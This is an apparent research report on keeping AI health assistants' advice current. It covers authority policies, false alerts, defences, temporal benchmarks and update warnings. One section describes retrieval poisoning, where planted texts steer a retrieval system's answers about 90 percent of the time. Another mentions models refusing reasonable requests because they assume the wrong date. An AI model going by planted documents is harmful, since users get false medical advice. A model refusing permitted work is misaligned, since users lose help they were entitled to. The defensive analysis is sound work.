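The federal government launched an assistant, America.gov, on September 29, 2026. The government says it answers only from official government sources, which for health questions include agencies that Kennedy oversees. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked it 37 questions on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found both right and wrong answers. Neither test compared an assistant's answers before and after a change in guidance, so neither measures update delay.

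### Four policies for choosing an authority

An operator could have its assistant follow the legally responsible body. This rule is predictable, and it spares a software company from judging medical disputes. It would have handled the August order correctly, because the order had no power to change the schedule. But the assistant would also have given the shorter schedule for the 70 days before the judge blocked it, and repeated the autism text. The operator would have to watch the courts as well as the CDC's website. The law also divides responsibility among different bodies. The FDA approves vaccines, the CDC recommends them, and states decide which ones schools require.

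Following the weight of evidence would have avoided the worst of this, since a vaccine's effects don't depend on who sits on a panel. But it is hard to decide who should weigh the evidence. The model may give too much weight to whatever its training data repeated most often, which in an emergency is usually the old advice. If the operator does it, a private company is overruling public officials who are at least answerable to courts and voters. The evidence may also be poor, as it was for masks in April 2020.

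The same freedom can work against medical consensus. On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy said AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and suggested it might contradict official claims about what vaccines do. An operator who shared Kennedy's views could defend an assistant that contradicts that consensus by saying it follows the evidence.

Under a third policy, the assistant presents the disagreement, naming each body and giving the date of its advice. Users can then check the answer and understand why their doctor and a government website differ. However, this makes the answer longer, and someone in a hospital bed may want a yes or no. It can also create false balance. "The CDC and the AAP disagree about autism" would be accurate but misleading if the answer didn't also describe the research. The assistant also shouldn't look for a dispute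 when the bodies agree on the question asked.

Answering by location is the most useful policy for people who want to know which vaccines they can get, because states often tie pharmacists' authority to give vaccines, and insurers' duty to pay for them, to a particular body's recommendations. But the assistant needs to know where the person is, and state rules change too. Virginia stopped following the CDC's childhood guidance in February 2026, after a new governor took office. ASTHO's *States Seek Policy Guidance Beyond ACIP Vaccine Recommendations* describes a state law that dropped ACIP as a source for school vaccine rules until July 1, 2026. Unless legislators acted, the earlier wording would return that day, possibly without anyone publishing a new page.

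Some states may offer little guidance to follow. CIDRAP's *US states took divergent actions in absence of federal COVID vaccine guidance* reports that three states limited their health departments' authority over COVID-19 rules or communication. Knowing where someone lives also doesn't settle every insurance question, because states can't regulate the benefits of employers that pay for their workers' care directly. Those plans cover 57 percent of people with insurance through an employer.

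### One question under all four

Suppose a parent asks, "Does my baby need a hepatitis B vaccine at birth?" The mother has tested negative for the virus. In February 2026, the CDC left this decision to parents and clinicians. The court's ruling in March restored the recommendation for all newborns, which the AAP had never dropped.

| Policy | Answer in February 2026 | Answer in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
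| Legally responsible body | Decide with your doctor | Yes |
| Weight of evidence | Yes. Babies infected at birth usually stay infected for life, and the vaccine prevents most of these infections | The same |
| Present the disagreement | The AAP recommends it for all newborns, and the CDC now leaves it to you and your doctor | Yes. Both recommend it, though the CDC briefly did not |
| User's location | Yes in a state that follows the AAP, "decide with your doctor" in one that follows the CDC | Yes in both |

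In October, all four policies lead to the same advice. An operator who tested them then could easily conclude that the choice didn't matter, so it would be better to test them on dates when the authorities disagreed.

The right source depends on the question. The assistant should answer "What does the CDC recommend?" from the schedule legally in force, "Is it safe?" from the evidence, and "Can I get it at my pharmacy?" from the state's rules. Where the bodies differ, or recently did, it should add who recommends what and since when. A good answer in October might have been: "Yes. The AAP and the CDC schedule now in force both recommend it for all newborns. You may have seen different CDC advice earlier this year, before a court set it aside in March."

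### A false alarm from a genuine source

All four policies assume that a notice is genuine and that its sender meant to send it. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false emergency alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. It ended with "This is not a drill." During a drill, an employee of the state's emergency management agency had mistaken a practice message for a real one and sent a live alert. The software let one person send one without a colleague's approval.

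The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it that it was false. At 8:20 the agency posted on social media that there was no threat. The correction reached phones only at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert, partly because the agency had no message prepared for a false alarm. The agency later wrote one and began requiring two people to approve every alert.

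An assistant connected to the alert system would have told people to take shelter. Removing the alert from its index at 8:12 would have changed its later answers but, like the agency's cancellation, would not have notified people the assistant had already warned.

### Planted documents

Attackers can also write false notices. Zou, Geng and colleagues tested this in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) by adding false texts to the collections that retrieval systems search. Five such texts per targeted question produced the answer they wanted about 90 percent of the time, even in a collection of millions. However, they could add texts directly to the collection, whereas a real attacker would first have to get pages past a search engine's crawler and filters.

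A sudden change in guidance makes it easier to plant a false notice. For the first few hours, few genuine pages compete with it, and people expect the advice to differ from what they remember. An operator can keep most planted pages out by searching only approved websites, as GOV.UK Chat does. America.gov has a similar restriction, but the restriction can't protect users from disputed text on an approved site, and it leaves out sources such as the AAP.

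### Defences and their costs

A signed feed is the most direct protection against forgery. The agency uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of each notice, and the operator checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes "ten days" to "five days", the check fails. But an old notice still passes, so an attacker could resend the CDC's mask advice from March 2020 with its original signature. To prevent this, the signed text has to include a date and a version number, and the operator's program has to reject any notice older than the latest one it has.

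Signatures cost agencies money and effort, and an operator who accepted only signed notices would miss advice from every body that didn't sign. They also can't show whether advice is correct:

| False or disputed notice | Signature check | Second source | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged page on another website | Catches it | Usually catches it | May catch it |
| Notice from a stolen agency account | Catches it unless the thief also has the key | Usually catches it | May catch it |
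| Alert sent in error, as in Hawaii | Misses it | Catches it if the source has its own information | Misses it without contacting someone who knows |
| Deliberate change that experts dispute | Misses it | Reveals the dispute | Has to apply the operator's policy |

A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. A news report that the CDC had changed its autism page confirmed what was on the page, but not whether it was true. During Hawaii's false missile alert, the military could have confirmed that no missile was coming, but a television station relaying the alert could not.

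Both a second source and a human reviewer take time, and whether to wait depends on which error is worse. Let p be the chance that a notice is false, F the harm per hour of repeating a false notice, and M the harm per hour of withholding a genuine one. If checking takes the same time either way and always finds the truth, publishing first does less harm when

p × F < (1 − p) × M

Suppose withholding a real missile alert is 50 times as harmful as repeating a false one. The assistant should then publish at once unless the chance of a false alarm is above 50/51, or about 98 percent. Now suppose a false notice about a new dose of a medicine is 20 times as harmful as leaving the old dose in place while someone checks a real notice. The operator should then wait if the chance that the notice is false is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. These ratios are invented, but they show why one approval rule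 for all reversals would be a mistake. When an assistant publishes before checking, it should name the agency and the time of the notice so that readers can understand any later correction.

An audit trail records which notice changed an answer, when the notice arrived and who approved it. On its first day, the America.gov chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing official assessments. A day later it declined to discuss past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings. A public log of changes would have shown this without recording users' conversations.

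Rollback, which restores an earlier version, limits the damage when the other defences fail, but it can also bring back old advice. On September 21, 2020, restoring the whole index to its state four days earlier would have removed the CDC's aerosol draft, but also the correct new testing advice that the agency posted the same day as the draft. Restoring only the affected page avoids this. Keeping only one previous version isn't enough, because the March 2026 ruling returned the childhood schedule to a version more than nine months old. After any rollback, someone still has to clear the answers cached while the false notice was in use.

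## Tests of whether models know which advice applies when

After a court ruling in March 2026, the right answer to a question about a newborn's hepatitis B vaccine depended on whether the question was about February or April. Researchers have built several tests of whether models can tell which advice applied at which time, but many of these tests combine four abilities in one score.

Suppose someone had asked about the CDC's mask advice on August 1, 2021, five days after the agency extended it to vaccinated people in some areas:

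| Ability | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the latest advice | Should vaccinated people wear masks in shops? | Yes, where transmission is substantial or high |
| Recalling earlier advice | What was the CDC's advice to vaccinated people in June? | They could stop wearing masks in most indoor places |
| Ordering versions | Which came first, the advice that vaccinated people could stop or the advice that everyone should wear a mask where transmission was high? | The advice that they could stop |
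| Applying the right version to a dated case | A vaccinated man went shopping without a mask on July 20 in a county with high transmission. Was he following CDC advice? | Yes, because the stricter advice began on July 27 |

Most people in an emergency need only the first question answered. The last question matters to anyone whose case started before a change, such as a worker in a dispute with an employer about what the rules were at the time. A model that always gives the newest advice would get the first question right and the second and fourth wrong, and an average score would not show which ones it missed.

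### From news questions to official rules

Early tests mostly measured whether models could keep up with the news. StreamingQA (2022) used dated news articles and gave models newer ones in stages, although Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) count only four stages in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* RealTime QA (2023) published new questions every week. FreshQA (2023) sorted its questions by how quickly the answers change and included some with false premises.

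*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to covering all four abilities. It tested 15 models on facts that change over time, such as who led a country or company and which club an athlete played for. GPT-4o did best overall, answering 72 percent of questions about a given date correctly. It put two events in the right order 95 percent of the time when the prompt included their dates and 87 percent of the time when it didn't.

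The model did much worse when it had to add a number of days to a date and then recall who held the post on the resulting date, answering 45 percent correctly. Accuracy rose to 60 percent when the researchers gave the interval in years. Some errors that look like poor knowledge of the past are therefore arithmetic errors, which could also make an answer about when isolation ends wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a paragraph from the wrong period. The scores of five models fell by an average of 18 percent when a question about the present came with an outdated paragraph, and by 48 percent when a question about the past came with a current one. If an operator removes every expired page from an assistant's index, the assistant may therefore give today's advice to someone who asks about last month, unless it can search a separate store of old versions.

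Facts about presidents and footballers have no official text announcing that one has replaced another. Customs rules do, and Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, built a harder test from 644 of them, issued by Bangladesh between 1969 and 2025. The test, called TIDE, has 3,050 questions. Nine models answered from memory, then with clauses that a search had retrieved, and then with the full documents. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

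| Task | From memory | Retrieved clauses | Full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right rule, code or date from four options | 69.6% | 84.5% | 91.9% |
| Put rules in order with their dates removed | 25.7% | 31.4% | 66.2% |
| Give the value in force on a stated date | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Do the same for a date such as "three years later" | 11.1% | 32.4% | 59.7% |
| Ignore a statement of the wrong version | 1.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% |

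Retrieval hardly helped with ordering because searching by meaning finds some of the amendments and misses others. The test in the last row resembles the forgotten notice in an assistant's standing instructions. No model scored more than about 25 percent on it, even with the official clauses placed above the wrong statement.

The scoring is strict, so an answer with the right duty rate but the wrong date usually gets no credit. The documents also mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, so some errors may have little to do with versions. A health agency's page in plain English should be easier, but these results don't show by how much.

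### TempoMed-Bench

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* introduced TempoMed-Bench in May 2026, a benchmark built from real changes in clinical guidelines. The researchers started with 23,195 articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. A language model picked out the guidelines and traced earlier ones by the same organisation on the same topic, which produced 3,411 guideline histories. Where the full texts were available, models then extracted recommendations that had changed, checked that the old and new versions addressed the same decision, and turned each change into a multiple-choice question, for a total of 721 questions.

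Each question describes a case and names a guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know". In one case, a Korean woman has diabetes, a large waist and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. She is not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25, but she is obese under the 2024 guideline, which also includes waist size or body fat as criteria.

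GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.69 percent of the time and the outdated advice 15.05 percent:

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either wrong alternative | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% | 8.89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 8.98% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% | 9.12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.59% | 0.18% |

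GPT-5 picked the outdated option five times as often as the two wrong alternatives combined. This suggests its mistakes were mostly real old advice, although a language model wrote the wrong alternatives and they may have been easier to rule out. GPT-4o's low score comes largely from declining to answer, which does less harm than giving old advice.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. The researchers attribute this to older guidelines appearing more often in training data, as Vladika and colleagues found with Cochrane reviews.

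The multiple-choice format may also have made the drop look less sharp. One published example describes a radiotherapy team that already plans to automate parts of its safety checklist. The correct option recommends automation and is also the longest, so a model could guess it without having seen the guideline. If many questions are like this, models could score quite well on guidelines published after their training ended.

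The same habit would cause wrong answers to questions about the past. To test recall of earlier advice, the researchers changed only the year in each question, so that the outdated option became the correct one. Accuracy on historical advice was between 25 and 54 percent of accuracy on current advice, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that models may forget old guidelines during training. A preference for the more modern-looking option would produce the same result, and the test can't show which explanation is right.

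Another part of the test comes closest to measuring the fourth ability. For guidelines with exactly two versions, the researchers asked whether a model agreed with the old statement and with the new one, as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Its answers should switch in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did so in 2 of 55 cases (3.64 percent) and followed an irregular pattern in 43 (78.18 percent).

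This result is probably less bad than it sounds. Each case needs 54 answers, and if one wrong answer makes the pattern irregular, a model that is right 98 percent of the time would produce a perfect pattern in only about a third of cases. The ideal pattern also requires the model to agree with the old statement for years before the old guideline existed, when "no" would be a fair answer. Still, 2 in 55 is far too few for anyone to rely on a model's memory of when advice changed.

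### Adding search to the same questions

The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two research systems that can search for guidelines, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The results changed by between −3.15 and +14.14 percentage points:

| Model and search system | Current advice | Change | Historical advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.10% | | 27.35% | |
| With ToolUniverse | 76.90% | −1.20 | 30.93% | +3.58 |
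| With Biomni | 79.20% | +1.10 | 29.56% | +2.21 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.70% | | 37.73% | |
| With ToolUniverse | 85.30% | +5.60 | 51.87% | +14.14 |
| With Biomni | 76.55% | −3.15 | 43.62% | +5.89 |

GPT-5's score without search is nine points higher here than in the main results, so the changes with search are meaningful only within this table. The largest gain is on historical advice, where a document could add the most to what the model already knew. Search raised scores on current advice in two of the four comparisons and lowered them in the other two.

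In one failure, the system found the right Spanish guideline on a rare tumour, but the model answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. The researchers blame conflicts between the documents, a problem that also appeared in *HoH*.

### Advice that was never official

ConflictMedQA, whose first version in 2025 was called DriftMedQA, instead uses made-up outdated advice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* describes how the researchers took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and hand-wrote an "outdated" version of each that contradicted it. They changed, for example, an age limit, a diagnostic threshold, the strength of the recommendation or the treatment.

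A language model then wrote 11 patient scenarios for each of the two versions of the 195 recommendations, 4,290 in total. Ten of the 11 added a social factor or a source of bias, such as a patient who had diagnosed themselves, and one added nothing. In every scenario, the model being tested had to endorse or reject a piece of advice.

GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90 percent of its scenarios but also endorsed the invented old advice in about 60 percent. The figures for Qwen2.5 72B were 92 and 72 percent. Ministral 8B, a small model, endorsed the old advice only 20 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the seven, but it rejected most of the current advice too. Its average across the two tasks was no higher than 60 percent, so it can have endorsed at most about 40 percent of the current advice.

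The researchers tried two remedies. One was retrieval from a collection of the 195 current recommendations, which found the right one 92 percent of the time. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to give the better of two responses to the same input. Combining them worked best on all three small models that received the combination. Without either remedy, Llama 3 8B endorsed both versions of a recommendation in 45 percent of the pairs where it endorsed at least one. That share was 70 percent with retrieval alone, 43 percent with DPO alone and 26 percent with the two combined.

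Two of the three models did worse with retrieval alone, perhaps because a document on the same subject made the old advice sound more plausible. The researchers used DPO to train each model until it had memorised all 195 pairs, then tested it on new scenarios about the same advice. DPO has a different weakness in an emergency, because it trains a model to reject old advice that an agency may later bring back. An operator who had used it with the CDC's testing advice of August 2020 would have trained the model to reject the advice that the agency brought back 25 days later.

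### Constructed and real outdated advice compared

Inventing advice lets researchers change one detail while keeping the rest the same, and they don't have to wait for an agency to revise its guidance. But nobody published the invented advice as a guideline, so a model that endorses it is not repeating official advice it learned in training. It may just tend to agree with plausible sentences. ConflictMedQA tests that tendency well, but it is a poor test of whether a model retains old advice from training.

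*When Facts Change* (2025) criticises tests that rely on artificial conflicts and draws its own questions from real, dated documents. According to Sobhani and colleagues, these documents include updates from the World Health Organization.

GPT-4o endorsed invented old advice in 60 percent of ConflictMedQA scenarios but chose real old advice in fewer than 8 percent of TempoMed-Bench questions. The tests use different formats, so the gap doesn't show that models are less likely to accept real old advice. ConflictMedQA presents one piece of advice for the model to judge, while TempoMed-Bench shows the current and outdated options side by side and lets the model decline, which GPT-4o did more than a third of the time. A user's question such as "I heard healthy people don't need masks, is that right?" is closer to the ConflictMedQA format.

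### Noticing a change and applying all of it

Real revisions can also be used to test whether a model gets the details of a change right. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions from 275 guideline histories. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. Another model judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that mattered in the revision.

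The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, detected 98.0 percent of the changes and was clinically correct 91.6 percent of the time, but included the whole revision in only 77.9 percent of its answers. Qwen3 4B did worse, particularly when a new recommendation replaced an old one outright. It detected 94.5 percent of those changes but fully included only 41.1 percent.

Few of the incomplete answers repeated old advice. Only 5.9 percent of Qwen3 4B's answers kept any, and telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence cut this to 4.3 percent but did not reliably make the answers more complete. Common faults included leaving out a condition or naming the wrong group of patients, and longer recommendations were harder to reproduce in full. For the mask reversal, such an answer would recommend a cloth covering but omit the exception for children under two.

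Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 300 answers, weighted towards difficult cases, and judged only 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong. That is still a lot, because the test gives the model both versions of the guidance, while a deployed assistant first has to find them.

### What the tests miss in an emergency

Multiple-choice tests overstate how well models answer users' questions, because someone asking about masks doesn't supply a list of options that includes the right answer. In TIDE, GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent when it could choose from four options and 75 percent when it had to produce the value in force on a given date.

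The changes in TempoMed-Bench are also too slow for testing emergency advice. Many of its histories cover several years, and it identifies guidelines only by year, so the CDC's mask advice from March and April 2020 would have the same date. A model could do very well on the benchmark and still be unable to distinguish between advice issued two days apart.

The answer keys go out of date as well, so a model can lose marks for a correct new answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this distorts tests of factual accuracy. Medical guidance also differs between regions, as *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out, so a question that doesn't name a country may have two right answers.

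Most of the models tested are old. The models in ConflictMedQA date from 2024, TempoMed-Bench includes nothing newer than GPT-5, and none of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models will probably do better, since the gap between noticing a change and fully applying it was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol (20 points) than for the open models (26 to 37 points).

These tests also leave out most of the assistant, a problem that a better model wouldn't fix. They give a model a question, sometimes with documents or a search tool. None includes a crawler that hasn't visited recently, a cache of old answers or an outdated line in the standing instructions, so none can measure the delay between a change in guidance and a change in the assistant's answers.

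### A replay test

An operator could measure the delay directly by replaying an emergency. Testers would set up a private copy of the relevant websites, add guidance day by day according to its publication date, and ask the whole assistant the same questions at regular intervals. They would keep the pages that hospitals and schools never updated, because an assistant could also find those pages in a real emergency.

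Kim and colleagues have already tested the central idea on 14 models. They gave the models texts, including whole novels, one short passage at a time and asked the same questions after each passage. The correct answer to each question changed an average of 4.7 times. On the novels, average accuracy was 65 percent for the questions whose answers changed least often and 53 percent for those whose answers changed most often. Some models kept an old answer after the correct one had changed, while others changed their answer when nothing relevant had happened. A replay test has to catch both errors, so it also needs questions whose answers should stay the same.

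The test should also include a notice the assistant should ignore or stop following, like the CDC's aerosol draft, and a return to earlier advice, like the testing reversal of September 2020. Otherwise, an assistant that immediately adopts every new page would get a perfect score.

The simplest script would be the real events of 2020, but today's models were trained on accounts of the whole pandemic. On the replayed April 2, a model might give the advice of April 3 from its training data, and the testers would wrongly record an update. They could instead use changes made after the model's training cutoff. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one test could use the White House's August 2026 order on childhood vaccines, which should not change the answer about the CDC's schedule. Testers could also invent a disease and an agency, which would give them full control over the dates. The model's weights would then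 contain no old advice, so the test would cover the index, cache and instructions but not the effect of outdated training data.

If testers replay each day in an hour, a cache that keeps answers for 24 hours will keep them for 24 simulated days. To avoid this, they would have to speed up every clock in the system by the same amount or run the test in real time.

### Scoring three days

Suppose an agency reverses its mask advice at 9:00 a.m. on the first day but doesn't change its advice on N95s. Every 12 hours, testers ask two assistants each question 20 times in different wordings. They label each answer about masks "new", "old" or "neither", so that "check with your doctor" doesn't count as an update. The results below are invented, and to keep them simple, none of the answers is "neither".

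| Hours after the change | A: old mask answers | A: wrong N95 answers | B: old mask answers | B: wrong N95 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 24 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 36 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 48 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 60 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 72 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The answer counts as changed in the first round where more than half of the replies are new. From that round on,

remaining old share = old answers ÷ all answers

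Assistant A switched to the new advice within 12 hours of the reversal, but 24 of its 120 answers from then on still gave the old advice. Assistant B switched between 24 and 36 hours after the reversal, and none of its remaining 80 answers gave the old advice.

| Score | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Update delay | Up to 12 hours | 24 to 36 hours |
| Remaining old share | 20% | 0% |
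| Wrong N95 answers in all rounds | 0% | 13% |
| Estimated old answers to real users | 6,325 | 20,000 |

The last row reuses the earlier pattern of 20,000, 7,000 and 3,000 questions over the three days. On that pattern, B's slow start leads to far more old answers than A's lingering errors do. If people then asked 1,000 questions a day, A would take more than two months to give as many old answers as B gave on the first day.

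The scores can also help locate the fault. A probably has an old page or saved answer that it uses only for some wordings of the question. B was slow to adopt the change and then applied it too broadly, so it needs faster updates and a notice that mentions N95s.

Twenty answers per round give only a rough estimate. None of B's 80 answers was old, but its true rate of old answers could still be nearly 4 percent. At 10,000 questions a day, that would mean almost 400 people getting old advice. Testing more wordings would narrow the estimate, and asking every hour on the first day would measure the delay more precisely when it matters most.

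## Whether an assistant should say its information may be out of date

In the invented test, Assistant B gave an estimated 20,000 people the old mask advice on the first day after it changed. A warning such as "this may have changed recently" would have given some of them a reason to look elsewhere. But the same warning would have cast needless doubt on B's answers about N95s, which were still correct that day. An assistant therefore needs some way to tell which of its answers might be out of date, so that it can add the warning only to those.

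### Whether a model can tell what it knows

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' knowledge with their claims about it. Its test, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including month-end share prices, interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, and monthly figures such as inflation.

Each model first picked the right value from a short list. A separate prompt listed every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The model's choice in that second prompt showed whether it claimed to know the fact.

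The researchers measured knowledge on only 1,340 of the facts because they left out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also scored interest-rate decisions so that a model gained nothing by always answering "unchanged". A model that guessed would score about 27 percent.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
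|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Only the first column is limited to the 1,340 facts, so small differences between the columns mean little. The difference is large for GPT-5, which answered 76 percent of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38 percent. It correctly answered 61 percent of those it denied knowing. The two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70 percent of the facts but did only slightly better than guessing.

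When advice may be out of date, the more dangerous error is for a model to claim knowledge of a period it has learned nothing about. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. GPT-5's claims of knowledge ended in the same quarter as its actual knowledge, and it denied knowing nearly all of the 231 later facts.

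If GPT-5 had given a warning whenever it denied knowing a fact, almost all of those later facts would have come with one. But GPT-5 also denied knowing 46 percent of the 1,109 earlier facts, and it answered three-quarters of those correctly. About half of its roughly 740 warnings would therefore have been on earlier facts it could get right.

These facts are all financial, and models may be better or worse at judging what they know about health guidance. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59 percent of the time but claimed to know the answer 5 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller for the Federal Reserve's decisions, which are more like health guidance because an official body announces them and newspapers explain them.

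A more important difference is that every FinDendro question names a date, which a model can compare with the end of its training, while a question like "Do I need a mask in a shop?" does not. A model trained up to the end of March 2020 would have been right to report that its training covered the CDC's advice, but on April 4 it would have had no way of detecting that the advice had changed. Even a model that perfectly assessed what its training covered would need information about how much time had passed since then.

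### What year a model takes it to be

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. They asked models for the year directly, for example by telling them to begin a story with the current year. They also gave models the opening words "In 2022 there", with many different years, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past form such as "was" or a present or future form such as "is" or "will". The first year in which the present and future forms win is the year that the model's grammar implies.

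In instruction-trained models, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. A model used long after its training will therefore tend to start from the wrong year unless someone tells it the date.

Telling an assistant the date only partly works. The researchers put "The current year is" and a year in the standing instructions of a small model, OLMo 2 1B, and tested each year from 1900 to 2250. A version trained with a line like this stated the right year 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for a version without that training. In both versions, the year implied by the grammar matched the year in the instructions in fewer than 2 percent of cases and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

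Larger models did not solve the problem. Qwen3.5 27B stated all 351 years correctly, but its grammar matched only 53 percent of them. Fine-tuning and weight editing could each change the stated year, but neither reliably changed both the year and the grammar.

Sometimes a model gets the date so wrong that it refuses a reasonable request. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 reports of this by programmer Simon Willison and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In the European broadcasters' study, Gemini made a related mistake when it described Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility. In an emergency, a model working from last year's date could treat a notice dated today as a forecast or a forgery.

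### What supplying the date fixes

An operator should still put the date in the instructions so that the model can tell users what day it is, work out how old a document is, and check whether advice has passed its end date. Ahmed and colleagues found, however, that models make poor use of a document's date when no end date is stated. A program should insert the current date with each question, because a date typed in by hand will be wrong the next day.

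LLMLagBench showed that models often report the wrong training cutoff, so the current date alone isn't enough to establish how old a model's knowledge is. The operator can supply the stated cutoff along with the date. OpenAI (2025) lists the knowledge cutoff among the facts an assistant can normally share with users.

Telling a model the date also doesn't add to its knowledge. Qian and colleagues told models to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the fact in question. This changed how the models described their answers but had almost no effect on which answers they gave. GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome in 39 percent of its answers without the instruction and 1 percent with it, while its accuracy went from 76 to 75 percent. Results were similar for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, but DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37 to 46 percent.

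Adding "Today is April 4" could similarly make a health assistant warn people more often without making it any better at identifying the advice that had changed.

### The case for a warning in every answer

If a model can't reliably tell which of its answers are out of date, the operator could attach a warning to all of them. Every answer affected by a change in guidance would then carry a warning, and the model wouldn't have to judge which answers need one.

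*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) similarly recommends a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is and how easily the user might misunderstand. It warns that people may mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's advice. Fluency can just as easily make old advice sound current.

Researchers sent 500 common patient questions to 17 language models, three times each, between February and April 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

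| Year of the model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is an unreliable baseline. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57 percent of its answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, never did. Across all the years, answers to questions about medicines and their interactions included disclaimers least often, at 2.5 percent.

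The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor, and they wouldn't have counted a line such as "my information ends in 2023" either. The decline therefore doesn't prove that models now warn less often about old information. The researchers also queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so the count leaves out any notice that an app displays around the answer. ChatGPT has one that asks users to check important facts, according to OpenAI.

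Readers can't use a notice that never changes to judge whether a particular answer is out of date. The notice also helps only if people check the answer. The Rutgers University data suggests a checking rate of 0.36 percent. If a warning raised that rate tenfold, about 430 of the 12,000 people who got an old answer in the first section's example would have checked it. An operator could help more of them by clearing the cache an hour earlier.

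### Warning only where it matters

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, says an assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The greater the uncertainty and the possible harm, the more explicit the assistant should be. The document lists outdated information as one cause of uncertainty, whether due to the model's knowledge cutoff or "rapidly changing circumstances".

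Under this policy, an assistant would have added a warning to an answer about isolation in January 2022, but not to one about washing a cut. Warnings would be less common, so each would be more informative.

The difficulty is recognising which subjects are changing, as it was for operators choosing fixed answers for Watson Assistant. A model that has no information about a change also has little evidence that anything has changed.

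### Looking it up instead

The October 2025 document also ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A warning therefore improves a wrong answer but makes a right one slightly worse. When looking the matter up works, it is better than answering from memory with or without a warning, because the assistant can then be confident and right.

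In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the population of Paraguay. In the recommended answer, the assistant searches the web and gives an estimate as of January 8, 2025. The answer to avoid names the 2022 census as its source but calls the figure the current population. Including a date is therefore not enough if the answer still presents an old figure as current.

Population is an easy case, since everyone knows it keeps changing. A mask question in April 2020 was harder, because an assistant would have had to look up something it already had a clear official answer to. The search could also have returned an old page. Giving the source's date offers the reader some protection, but only if it is the date of the advice, not the date a crawler last copied the page.

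### The case for fewer caveats

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026 that cut unnecessary caveats. OpenAI made the change because such caveats can interrupt the flow of conversation. That is a weak reason to leave out a warning about health advice, but there are stronger ones.

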